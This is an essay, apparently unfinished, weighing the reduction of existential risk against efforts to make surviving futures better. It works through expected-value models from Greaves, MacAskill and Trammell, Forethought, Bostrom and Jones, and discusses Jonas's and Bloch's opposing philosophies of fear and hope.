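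Whether survival is worth protecting depends more on how likely very good and very bad futures are than on how heavily we weigh the bad ones. Suppose the chance of a very bad future is 1% instead of 10%, and the chance of a very good one is 19%. The expected value rises from 6 to 24, and the vaccine that moves one percentage point from extinction to survival adds 0.30 instead of 0.075. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness would still get an expected value of 22, so they would have nearly as much reason to want humanity to survive as someone who weighs them equally.

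## Is more to be gained by averting catastrophe or by making surviving futures better?

Work that makes a very good future more likely often makes a catastrophe less likely too. Greaves explains why with a simple model. Take some outcome, S, that is far better than its absence, and suppose that its absence is still far better than extinction. S might be that people develop advanced AI safely. To use invented numbers, let the future be worth 100 with S, 10 without it and 0 if humanity dies out, and give S a 50% chance:

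0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

Expected value would rise by 45 if S became certain and fall by 45 if S became impossible. Both changes are large compared with 55, so the first would be an existential eucatastrophe and the second an existential catastrophe. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

This stops being true when S is almost certain or almost impossible. If S has a 99% chance, expected value is 99.1, so securing S raises it by only 0.9, while losing S lowers it by 89.1. Losing S would still be a catastrophe, but getting it would hardly count as a eucatastrophe, because people already expect it. At 1%, the gain and loss are swapped, so getting S would be a eucatastrophe but losing it would hardly count as a catastrophe.

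Greaves's other exception is about what counts as an event. If people founded the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, they would do it at a particular time, but if they never did, there would be no moment at which the failure happened. Someone could therefore call the settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe.

These exceptions affect what we call the work more than how much good it does. In the example, raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 whether S starts at 1%, 50% or 98%, though a higher starting probability leaves fewer points to gain.

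Greaves also questions Cotton-Barratt and Ord's suggestion that preparing the world for future obstacles increases existential hope. If the obstacles are further dangers, she thinks, preparing for them is just an indirect way of reducing risk. Her candidates for future eucatastrophes include settling space, enhancing human abilities and building friendly AI. But a eucatastrophe is only worth working on if someone can make it more likely at a reasonable cost, and she leaves open whether any meet that condition.

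### Surviving and Flourishing

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, is more confident that people can improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing catastrophe. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) opens a series of essays arguing that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as important as ensuring that it survives.

He divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through. On his scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1.

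Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, derives the model. The expected value of the future is:

(chance of surviving × value if we survive) + (chance of not surviving × value if we don't)

The second part is about zero by definition, which leaves:

Expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as not surviving in any future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They also assume that nobody today can change humanity's chance of surviving in later centuries, and that Flourishing is positive. If it were negative, making survival more likely would do harm.

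MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. With 0.8 and 0.1:

Now: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Perfect Surviving: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02

Perfect Flourishing: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

The ratio varies enormously with the inputs. The table's first row is an invented case for comparison, and the other rows use MacAskill and Trammell's figures. The last column compares raising each factor by one percentage point.

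| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Gain from perfect Surviving | Ratio | Ratio for one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 | 99 |

Perfecting Flourishing gains more than perfecting Surviving whenever Flourishing is the lower of the two. So someone who thinks survivors will probably build a near-best future should care more about survival, even if they aren't especially worried about extinction.

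The ratio also depends on how we classify bad futures. MacAskill lists preventing a small group of people from seizing power as work on Flourishing, but a permanent world dictatorship is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Suppose a fifth of the surviving futures are dictatorships worth 0.01, just above the cut-off. If we count them as failures to survive, Surviving falls to 0.64 and the other surviving futures are worth about 0.12 on average. Perfecting those futures then gains about 0.56 and preventing all the failures gains about 0.04, so reclassifying the dictatorships is enough to lower the ratio from 36 to about 13.

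### From whole problems to the next dollar

The ratio of 36 compares the gains from perfecting each factor, which nobody can do. A donor deciding where to give needs to know how much difference the next dollar would make to each. Suppose $10 million (an invented figure) would raise Surviving by 0.1 percentage points. The gain would be 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Spending the money on Flourishing would do as much good if it raised Flourishing by one-eighth as much, or 0.0125 percentage points. That is a small improvement, but it may be more than anyone knows how to achieve.

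The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, held a debate week on "existential choices" in March 2025. Participants voted on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. This is a better question for donors than which problem is larger. But "extinction" is narrower than MacAskill's failure to survive. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless isn't literally extinction, so someone who spends her career preventing one could have voted for better futures, even though most people would say she is working to avert catastrophe.

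MacAskill and Trammell give another reason to think that work on survival gains less than it seems to. A world that needs saving is more likely to be badly run. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be in one of two states. If it is well run, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that she lives in the badly run world is:

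0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95

The future she has saved is therefore worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what she might have expected. This effect would be large if catastrophes mostly come from bad government, and much smaller if they come from bad luck, such as a faulty missile warning.

They also suggest that if humans died out, another species might evolve intelligence and build a civilisation, so human extinction wouldn't necessarily leave the future empty. They think this is more likely than not, which is a bold claim given that the Earth has produced only one civilisation-building species so far.

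### Why Flourishing might be low

Forethought calls the main argument for a low figure "no easy eutopia". A eutopia is a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%. According to the argument, only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great, and many that seem wonderful would fall far short.

History gives this some support. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. Many moral views also imply that something terrible is happening now. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere will point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, while someone who opposes abortion will point to more than 70 million abortions a year. They disagree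 about what the catastrophe is, but both think an otherwise successful society can lose much of its value through one serious mistake.

The happy, free society of a hundred billion people described earlier could make such a mistake without anyone noticing, and often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. The society might treat digital minds as software that people own, even if those minds matter morally. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control the government. People might also fill the future with machines that feel bliss but never learn anything or make a friend, which would be very good if only pleasure matters but a disaster if knowledge and friendship do too.

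Forethought illustrates this with a model in which a future's value is the product of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the value falls to 0.07, even though the average score is 0.74. If each score is random and independent of the others, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

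Multiplying the five scores assumes much of what the model is supposed to illustrate. If value were their average, one failure would reduce it far less. The scores are also unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make other decisions well too. If all five scores were the same random number, the expected value would be 1/6, about five times as high as with independent scores. That is still far below 1, so correlation weakens the argument but doesn't eliminate it.

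The answer also depends on whether value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. If it does, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one twenty-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Someone who finds that absurd and thinks the happy society is already close to the best should put Flourishing much higher, and the large ratios in the table would then disappear. Forethought argues, on philosophical grounds rather than as a forecast, that most theories which put a limit on value are demanding in practice too.

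Even if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, people might reach one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares the problem with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask whether future people will agree on what is good and act on it, or whether groups with different values could trade their way to a near-best result. They think reaching such a future will take a great deal of deliberate effort. Moral mistakes are also harder to notice than engineering failures, because a machine that crashes has obviously failed, while a society that has made a moral mistake may believe it has done well.

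### Should reducing existential risk be the only goal?

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok. It tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, uses an imaginary world government to argue against the rule. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 100:

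Without the government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

With the government: 1 × 95 = 95

Following Maxipok means choosing the government, although the result is worse by 4. The paper splits this difference into an "existential impact" of +1, from the lower chance of catastrophe, and a "trajectory impact" of −5, from the lower value of a future without catastrophe.

One failure doesn't show that a rule of thumb is bad. If the terrorists had posed a 10% risk, the government would have been the better choice, by 95 to 90. We need to know how often real decisions involve a large trade-off of this kind. Such trade-offs would be rare if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, because the only large gains would then come from moving from the first group to the second. Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if plausible futures varied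 continuously between those extremes, but he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best path over time.

In reply, *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an immortal dictator of the whole world, who might learn what is morally good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep from changing his mind. Or several groups might divide up space, and only some of them might use their share well. The future's value could then be almost anything between nothing and the best possible, depending on how much each group controlled. This is a convincing reason to expect some futures of middling value, although it doesn't show that they are likely.

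The paper adds that anyone unsure whether futures fall into two groups should plan for a spread of outcomes. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter similarly reasoned that life after very advanced AI could go in many different ways because people have such different ideas about it. The reply was that if you don't know who will win an election, you shouldn't infer that everyone will win and share power. It's true that uncertainty about the future isn't evidence that the future will be mixed. But a campaigner who doesn't know who will win still has to prepare for more than one result, and so does someone choosing how to improve the future.

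Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually fade. Dictatorships fall, values change, and a reform made today may make no difference in ten thousand years. The paper argues in reply that some institutions and values could be locked in, meaning that they would last indefinitely. People could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work that humans can, to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, an AI system can make exact copies of itself and check that its goals haven't changed. Groups that settle distant stars might also be able to hold them forever, because the distances would make attack so difficult. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

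Lock-in is the most speculative part of the argument, since nobody has built a government that lasts a million years or defended a star system. If nothing locks in, the effects of most attempts to improve the distant future will fade, and preventing extinction will be one of the few things that still matter then. But anyone who worries about a permanent dictatorship already accepts that lock-in is possible, and has to explain why only the very worst arrangements could last.

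*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok but still calls risk reduction important. It also recommends work on "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the decisions people make change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### Can anyone make the future better on purpose?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns tractability, or how much progress extra work would make. He and Trammell give several reasons for pessimism. Most people don't want to die, so campaigners against pandemics can appeal to that existing wish. Few people care whether distant galaxies are put to good use, and some would oppose rights for AI systems because those rights would cost them money. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on controlling AI, but rules for space or digital minds need legislation, and often agreement between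 countries.

Research on these decisions could also come too early or too late. Some of the decisions may arise only after AI has become much more capable, when AI systems could do the research better and today's work could be irrelevant. But AGI could also arrive before a new field has achieved anything, since AI safety took many years to develop. MacAskill and Trammell think the case for the more neglected areas is stronger if AGI is at least three years away.

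They argue in their defence that problems differ less in tractability than in size or neglect. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem. If a problem is one-tenth as tractable, each doubling solves 1% of it, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think few problems are much less tractable than that, except those that are impossible in principle or that nobody has any idea how to begin solving.

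This reply depends on the assumption that the work changes the future for the better. A vaccine researcher who fails usually leaves the disease no worse, but a campaigner who wins the wrong rights for digital minds could make the future worse for a very long time. Work on Flourishing may therefore do less good on average than its rate of visible progress suggests.

The more modest proposals avoid some of this difficulty. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and having major international laws expire unless countries renew them. Neither requires anyone to know what the ideal future looks like. Both are ordinary tasks for lawyers and diplomats, but the idea that they would affect what happens centuries later is a guess.

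#### Neglect

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. They accept that existential risk also gets too little attention, but expect that to change as people see the danger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. There is no similar unmet demand for improving the far future.

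Spending here is hard to count, because societies spend a great deal on courts, schools and democracy, all of which might improve the long-term future. MacAskill and Trammell reply that a well-funded area can contain a neglected problem. Many people work against autocracy in general, but very few work on preventing military coups using AI. That is a good example, but people who put catastrophe first would also support this kind of work.

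They put the difference in scale at around 100 times, so multiplying scale by neglect favours Flourishing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Yet MacAskill claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark". He must either think Flourishing is vastly harder to improve or not fully trust the figures, and both would be reasonable.

Vilhelm Skoglund and a co-author who posts as elteerkers make a more cautious argument in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (2023), which lists reasons for and against giving more attention to very positive futures. They disclose that they are partners and that elteerkers runs the Foresight Institute's hope programme. They argue that because so few people have studied the subject, a little research might reveal whether there is anything useful to do. This justifies paying for some research, but not moving a large share of the money now spent on preventing catastrophe.

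They also think that considering very positive futures can help people choose between ways of reducing existential risk. If two projects reduce that risk equally but one also makes a very good future more likely, that one is better. They suggest this might favour AI safety over nuclear security, because safe AI could bring much larger benefits than nuclear technology. It might also favour neglected green technology over campaigns to persuade people to use less fossil fuel. The principle is correct, but it helps only when two projects reduce risk about equally, and estimates of AI and nuclear risk are too uncertain for anyone to be confident that AI safety and nuclear security do.

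### Aiming at something nobody can describe

Skoglund and elteerkers point out that almost everyone wants humanity to survive, but people quickly disagree over descriptions of utopia. They cite the writer Holden Karnofsky, who found that utopias tend to sound dull because nothing goes wrong in them, uniform because everyone lives the same way, and alien because they differ so much from life today.

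MacAskill thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, rather than a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state from which society can find its way to a near-best future. It would probably have many moral views, many options still open and careful ways of making major decisions. It would also have very low existential risk, so anyone who accepts viatopia as a goal has a reason to work on preventing catastrophe.

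This reduces the problem of moral uncertainty but doesn't solve it. A society that preserves every moral view will preserve some terrible ones, and has to decide which groups to restrain. People also disagree about what counts as careful reflection. But they can agree on procedures more easily than on outcomes, as rival political parties do when they accept the same election rules.

The answer still depends heavily on values, including how much weight to give suffering. In a footnote to the collected series, *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. In the earlier example of four possible futures, a weight above 1.6 made humanity's prospects worse than extinction. MacAskill still suspects that pursuing very good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing vast amounts of suffering, because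 he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or careless harm and thinks the worst suffering risks are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain, and a somewhat gloomier forecast would reverse his conclusion.

#### The record of utopian projects

Skoglund and elteerkers take seriously the objection that utopian projects have often ended badly. They quote the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who describes failed communes, badly planned cities, and movements that believed they were building paradise and crushed anyone in their way. If the goal seems infinitely valuable, almost any cruelty can seem justified.

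Expected value gives only limited protection against this, because a fanatic can always claim that the prize is larger. MacAskill also relies on other moral limits. He doesn't think people should maximise good outcomes by any means whatever, and he says he isn't arguing for abandoning common sense when an abstract argument recommends something that seems clearly harmful. Viatopia also makes the usual utopian excuse harder to use, since a movement can't claim to be keeping many moral views alive while it silences its opponents. A government could still misuse the idea, as governments have used the danger of catastrophe to justify emergency powers.

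### Would it speed up dangerous AI?

Skoglund and elteerkers worry that enthusiasm for very good futures might attract people who want faster technology and underestimate its dangers. Those people might then build more capable AI without enough care. But enthusiasts who dislike talk of risk might listen to someone who starts with the benefits, and Skoglund and elteerkers suspect that changing their minds would be especially valuable. They offer this as an intuition, and want any discussion of good futures to strongly emphasize safety.

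Caring about the far future gives people little reason to speed up progress. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* considers several ways to affect the future besides preventing existential catastrophe, including faster progress and better values. In a future that lasts a million equally good years, making every year 1% better adds as much value as 10,000 extra years, while reaching every achievement one year sooner adds about one year's worth. According to Skoglund and elteerkers, Ord also finds that faster progress does harm if it brings extinction forward by the same amount of time.

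This is why several proposals for better futures would slow AI down. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international limits on computing power as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate before AGI. An investor who wants faster AI might quote MacAskill on how good the future could be, but much of what MacAskill recommends conflicts with that goal.

Skoglund and elteerkers say one of the main risks of their post is a similar misreading, that readers will take it as a case for moving resources away from existential risk. Skoglund thinks most people working on the long-term future should still direct their resources there. MacAskill's formula also gives a reason not to stop that work, because if neglect let Surviving fall from 0.8 to 0.4, Flourishing would have to double just to make up the loss.

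## Should averting catastrophe come first because it cannot be undone?

Someone who gives good and bad futures equal weight may still want to avert catastrophe first, because people who miss an opportunity can often try again, but nobody can try again after extinction. This is a sound reason only if the opportunity will still be there later.

Suppose a foundation has one team that can work on only one project at a time. One project makes extinction less likely, and the other improves the future if humanity survives. Each would add 5 to expected value, to use invented numbers. The danger arrives next year, but the improvement project would do as much good if it started later. Doing the survival project first and the improvement project second adds 10. The reverse order adds only 5, because the survival project starts too late to help. If both projects would be useless after next year, the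 team can complete only one in time, and either choice adds 5.

The permanence of extinction isn't a further reason to put preventing it first, because expected value already includes everything extinction would destroy. Giving it extra weight for being permanent would count the same loss twice.

### Doom before bliss

Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), gave catastrophe a stronger priority. He thought earlier moral philosophers could concentrate on the near and predictable effects of actions because nobody had the power to destroy or remake humanity. Modern technology has increased human power faster than people's ability to foresee the results. He concluded that because the stakes are so high and the forecasts so poor, people should heed prophecies of doom before prophecies of bliss.

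This rule rests on the principle that nobody may make humanity's existence or essence "a stake in the hazards of action". A woman may bet her own savings on a new business, but she must ask her neighbours before betting theirs, and nobody can ask people who haven't been born.

The word "essence" extends the principle well beyond extinction. Jonas worried that genetic engineers might produce descendants who lacked human dignity and didn't mind. According to *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, he thought their lack of protest would be "the gravest accusation", since their makers could have designed their wishes too. The principle could therefore rule out some futures that other people hope for, such as the enhancement of human abilities, which Greaves lists as a possible eucatastrophe.

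Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". People know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so imagining a ruined future helps them discover what they value. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, distinguishes this kind of fear from the fear of violent death, which arises without effort. Hardly anyone feels afraid for people living in 2300. Jonas thought we have a duty to imagine what might happen to them, and then to let it affect us.

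Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst case is enough to forbid an action, even if it is unlikely. Taken literally, this would forbid a cure for cancer that had one chance in a trillion of ending humanity. Refusing the cure might carry an equally small chance of ending humanity, and then the principle would forbid both using the cure and refusing it. The principle is much more plausible as a ban on taking substantial risks with everyone's existence to make life better.

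Its justification is also weak. Jonas modelled responsibility for the future on the care parents owe a newborn, who can offer nothing in return. He also argued that living things, by striving to stay alive, show that existence is better than non-existence. But Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that his starting point exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. That starting point may satisfy readers who already want humanity to continue, but it gives those who expect a future with more misery than happiness no reason to change their minds.

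Jonas even considered whether a benign tyranny, or a "noble lie" told to the public, might be necessary to prevent ecological collapse. Dinneen interprets these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into restraining themselves while they still have a choice. This charitable reading may be right. A real tyranny of that kind could become permanent, and would then destroy much of what Jonas wanted to protect.

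### Bloch's case for hope

Jonas titled his book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Principle of Responsibility") in reply to Ernst Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("The Principle of Hope"). Bloch was a Marxist who revived philosophers' interest in utopia and was for a time the leading philosopher of East Germany, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ernst Bloch*. The country's official ideologists soon decided that he had strayed from Marxism.

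Bloch argues in *The Principle of Hope* (1954–1959) that people have to learn hope. He was writing after the defeat of the Nazis, whom he called the creators of fear, and he thought a better feeling was overdue. He believed that fear is passive and achieves nothing, and that hope makes people look outwards and work for success, though he didn't think success was guaranteed. Grutza, who relates his ideas to today's geopolitical upheaval, stresses that for Bloch the future contains both what people fear and what they hope for. Bloch thought people could go beyond present conditions because history contains tendencies they can work with.

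This is more reasonable than a blind faith in progress, and part of it survives Jonas's criticism. But the purpose of Jonas's cultivated fear is also to make people act, so the two men disagree more about what to aim for than about whether to act.

Bloch hoped that technology would remove drudgery until people's jobs and hobbies became the same thing. Jonas made a technical and a moral objection. He calculated that giving everyone the living standards of rich countries would exhaust fossil fuels, and that the waste heat from nuclear power would disrupt the climate. Now that clean energy can replace most fossil fuels, the technical objection is much weaker than it was in 1979.

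The moral objection has held up better. Jonas thought people would lose their dignity once they noticed that nobody needed their work, and that they could postpone it or do it badly without harming anyone. He also thought that a life without torment or guilt wouldn't be recognisably human. This is a problem for a utopia where nothing depends on anyone, but less of one for a future without poverty or disease in which people still bring up children and look after their friends. Most hopeful writers have something closer to that future in mind.

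Jonas's criticism of utopianism extends beyond Marxism. In a passage of his preface quoted in Boyer's *The Ethics of Hans Jonas against (Marxist) Utopia* (2014), he claims that technological progress inherently tends towards utopianism, and that Marxism turned this tendency into an explicit goal. His criticism would therefore apply as much to a company that promises abundance through AI as to Bloch.

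### Why delay costs so little

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached a similar priority through an argument that Jonas would have disliked. He first estimated how much good people could do by reaching a very good future sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

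Preventing extinction still matters more than settling space quickly, because the stars will last for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of that time, whereas a delay loses only the beginning. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The calculation is short. Suppose the good future would last a billion years, that each year is equally valuable, and that humanity has a 99% chance of reaching it. Its expected length is:

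0.99 × 1,000 million = 990 million years

If people could make survival certain by waiting 10 million years, it would be:

1 × (1,000 million − 10 million) = 990 million years

At the break-even delay, the loss from waiting equals the gain from better odds of survival, so any shorter delay is worth accepting. If the chance of survival rose from 49% to 50%, the break-even delay would be 20 million years. Even a one-in-a-million improvement would justify a delay of about a thousand years. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who counts all lives equally.

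He didn't have to assume that suffering counts for more than happiness, but he did have to assume that future lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption because most people think that current lives usually are worth living. Readers who expect a worse future, or who give extra weight to suffering, may not accept it.

#### If the future is shorter or counts for less

The exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts and on whether later years count as much as earlier ones. A discount rate of 1% means each year counts 1% less than the year before. The table starts from a 99% chance of survival and applies the same calculation to other cases.

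| Assumption | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| The future lasts a billion years | 10 million years |
| The future lasts a million years | 10,000 years |
| The future lasts 10,000 years | 100 years |
| The future never ends, discounted at 0.1% a year | About 10 years |
| The future never ends, discounted at 1% a year | 1 year |

So even a small discount rate defeats the argument for very long delays. But discounting people's lives just because they come later is hard to defend. At 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as a death today, although the person who dies loses just as much.

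Doubts about the length of the future are more serious. Ord estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only about six years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore depends on humanity eventually becoming very safe. That could happen if, for instance, people spread so widely that no single disaster could reach them all, but nobody knows whether it will.

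#### If only people alive now count

Some people think it is no loss when a happy person never comes to exist. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people who are alive. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people. He considered this a disaster on the same broad scale as world poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not automatically come first.

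Averting catastrophe could still come first in practice. More than eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent at least 80 million deaths in expectation, about four times as many as the vaccine fund Gavi has prevented since 2000. A donor would then have to compare the costs, as with any other charity.

Delay also matters more on this view. Advanced technology might greatly extend people's lives, but those who die before it arrives would miss the benefit. Bostrom therefore accepted that someone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed.

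### Precaution and its critics

Many governments have adopted a milder version of Jonas's caution, called the precautionary principle. Under its usual legal form, governments should not wait for full scientific proof before preventing serious or irreversible damage. Jonas's book is often cited as the principle's philosophical foundation, but Bertrand argues that the two differ considerably. Regulators revise their precautions as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and he considered the duty to protect humanity absolute.

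The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may end up burning more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. A regulator who delays a new drug to protect patients from its side effects may leave others to die of the disease. People call these choices precautionary because they notice the risk being avoided and overlook the ones created.

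Sunstein is right, and his objection also applies to the literal version of Jonas's principle. But a government can compare the risks on both sides and still be especially careful about harms it could never repair, so the objection doesn't show that all risks deserve the same treatment. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. The objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation, because it counts the losses from both delay and danger.

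Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to enhance human beings, proposed a "proactionary principle" as a replacement. It protects people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants a restriction to count the benefits the restriction would prevent. More would consider restrictions only where a harm is both severe and reasonably probable.

This is good advice for most inventions. Engineers made aeroplanes safe largely by investigating crashes, and they could not have learned how if flying had been banned until someone proved it safe. But this method works only if people are left to learn from the accident. More's requirement that a harm be probable is also a bad test for extinction, because even a 1% chance of killing everyone is an excellent reason to stop.

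### Good futures that can't wait

The stronger reply to the argument from permanence is that some chances of a very good future, once missed, are also lost permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a lock-in can begin with something that looks temporary. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to extend his rule by another twenty, and then obtain AI capable enough to keep the regime in place indefinitely. His opponents would have to act before the regime became permanent.

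The first laws about digital minds or the settlement of space could be as hard to undo as a catastrophe. Even if nobody died, those laws could lead to a future half as good as it could have been, and people might be unable to correct the mistake. Someone who puts catastrophe first because it can't be undone has the same reason to care about these laws.

In practice this doesn't require rushing towards utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes between delaying a lock-in and improving it, and Bostrom's arithmetic is a strong argument for delay. If the future lasts a billion years, spending a century deciding how to settle space uses up one ten-millionth of it, and even a slightly better decision would be worth far more than the lost century.

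Waiting is risky mainly because a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. If a delay added a hundred years to a period in which humanity had a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it would reduce the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. Whether to wait therefore depends much more on how safe the delay would be than on how good the future could be.

### What this means for AI, nuclear war and climate change

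The case for putting irreversible catastrophes first is strongest for AI, which could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control. But AI is also the technology most likely to lock in laws and values, so preventing catastrophe and making good decisions about the future have similar deadlines. A group could reasonably work on both.

One could avoid this conclusion by claiming that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, but *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an awkward consequence. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, a civilisation with human origins would still exist, so on this view preventing such a takeover would no longer be a priority. Anyone who finds that absurd already believes that it matters permanently who controls the future and what they do with it.

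Nuclear war is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because billions of people might survive even a large one. They would still have books, tools and skills. Europe recovered from the Black Death after losing perhaps a third or more of its population. But survivors would depend on supply chains that no longer worked, and they would have less coal and oil to rebuild with, because earlier generations have used much of the most accessible supply. They might also rebuild under harsher governments, or fight again.

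Suppose, using invented numbers, that the survivors of a nuclear war have a 95% chance of recovering fully after 300 years and a 5% chance of never recovering. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, the 300-year delay takes up less than a millionth of it, while the 5% chance of never recovering is an expected loss of about a twentieth. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should therefore value anything that makes recovery more likely, such as emergency food plans and protected stores of seeds and technical knowledge. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive now should concentrate more on preventing the war, because recovery wouldn't bring back the dead even if it were certain.

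Jonas feared gradual catastrophe more than nuclear war, because he thought people's ordinary fear of nuclear war would usually restrain them. In the gradual catastrophe he had in mind, growth in production, consumption and population sets off processes that "run away from us on their own momentum". Climate change fits this description well, because temperatures will remain high for centuries after emissions stop unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air.

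Yet if climate change halved the value of the next thousand years and then did no further harm, the loss by Bostrom's calculation would be less than a millionth of the value of a billion-year future. On that view, climate change would matter mainly if it made extinction or a permanently bad future more likely. But a thousand years is about forty generations, and it would be strange to call their suffering negligible because the universe will last so long. A sensible climate policy has to count those generations for their own sake, and the fact that much of the damage will last for centuries is a good enough reason to cut emissions now.

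## How much danger from AI is a very good future worth?

Unlike fossil fuels and nuclear weapons, AI might bring either the catastrophe or the very good future. A person who takes both possibilities seriously has to weigh them against each other when deciding how fast to build it, because her hope is a reason to go faster and her fear is a reason to slow down.

We can't easily avoid the danger by building only harmless AI, because an AI too weak to threaten humanity is probably also too weak to cure most diseases. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a similar point in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), where he works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

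### Growth against extinction

Jones supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and that each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it. By then consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). If u(c) is how good life is at that level of consumption, and being dead counts as zero, society should choose T to maximise:

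e^(−δT) × u(c)

Another year of AI makes everyone richer but puts everyone's life at risk. The gain and the loss balance when:

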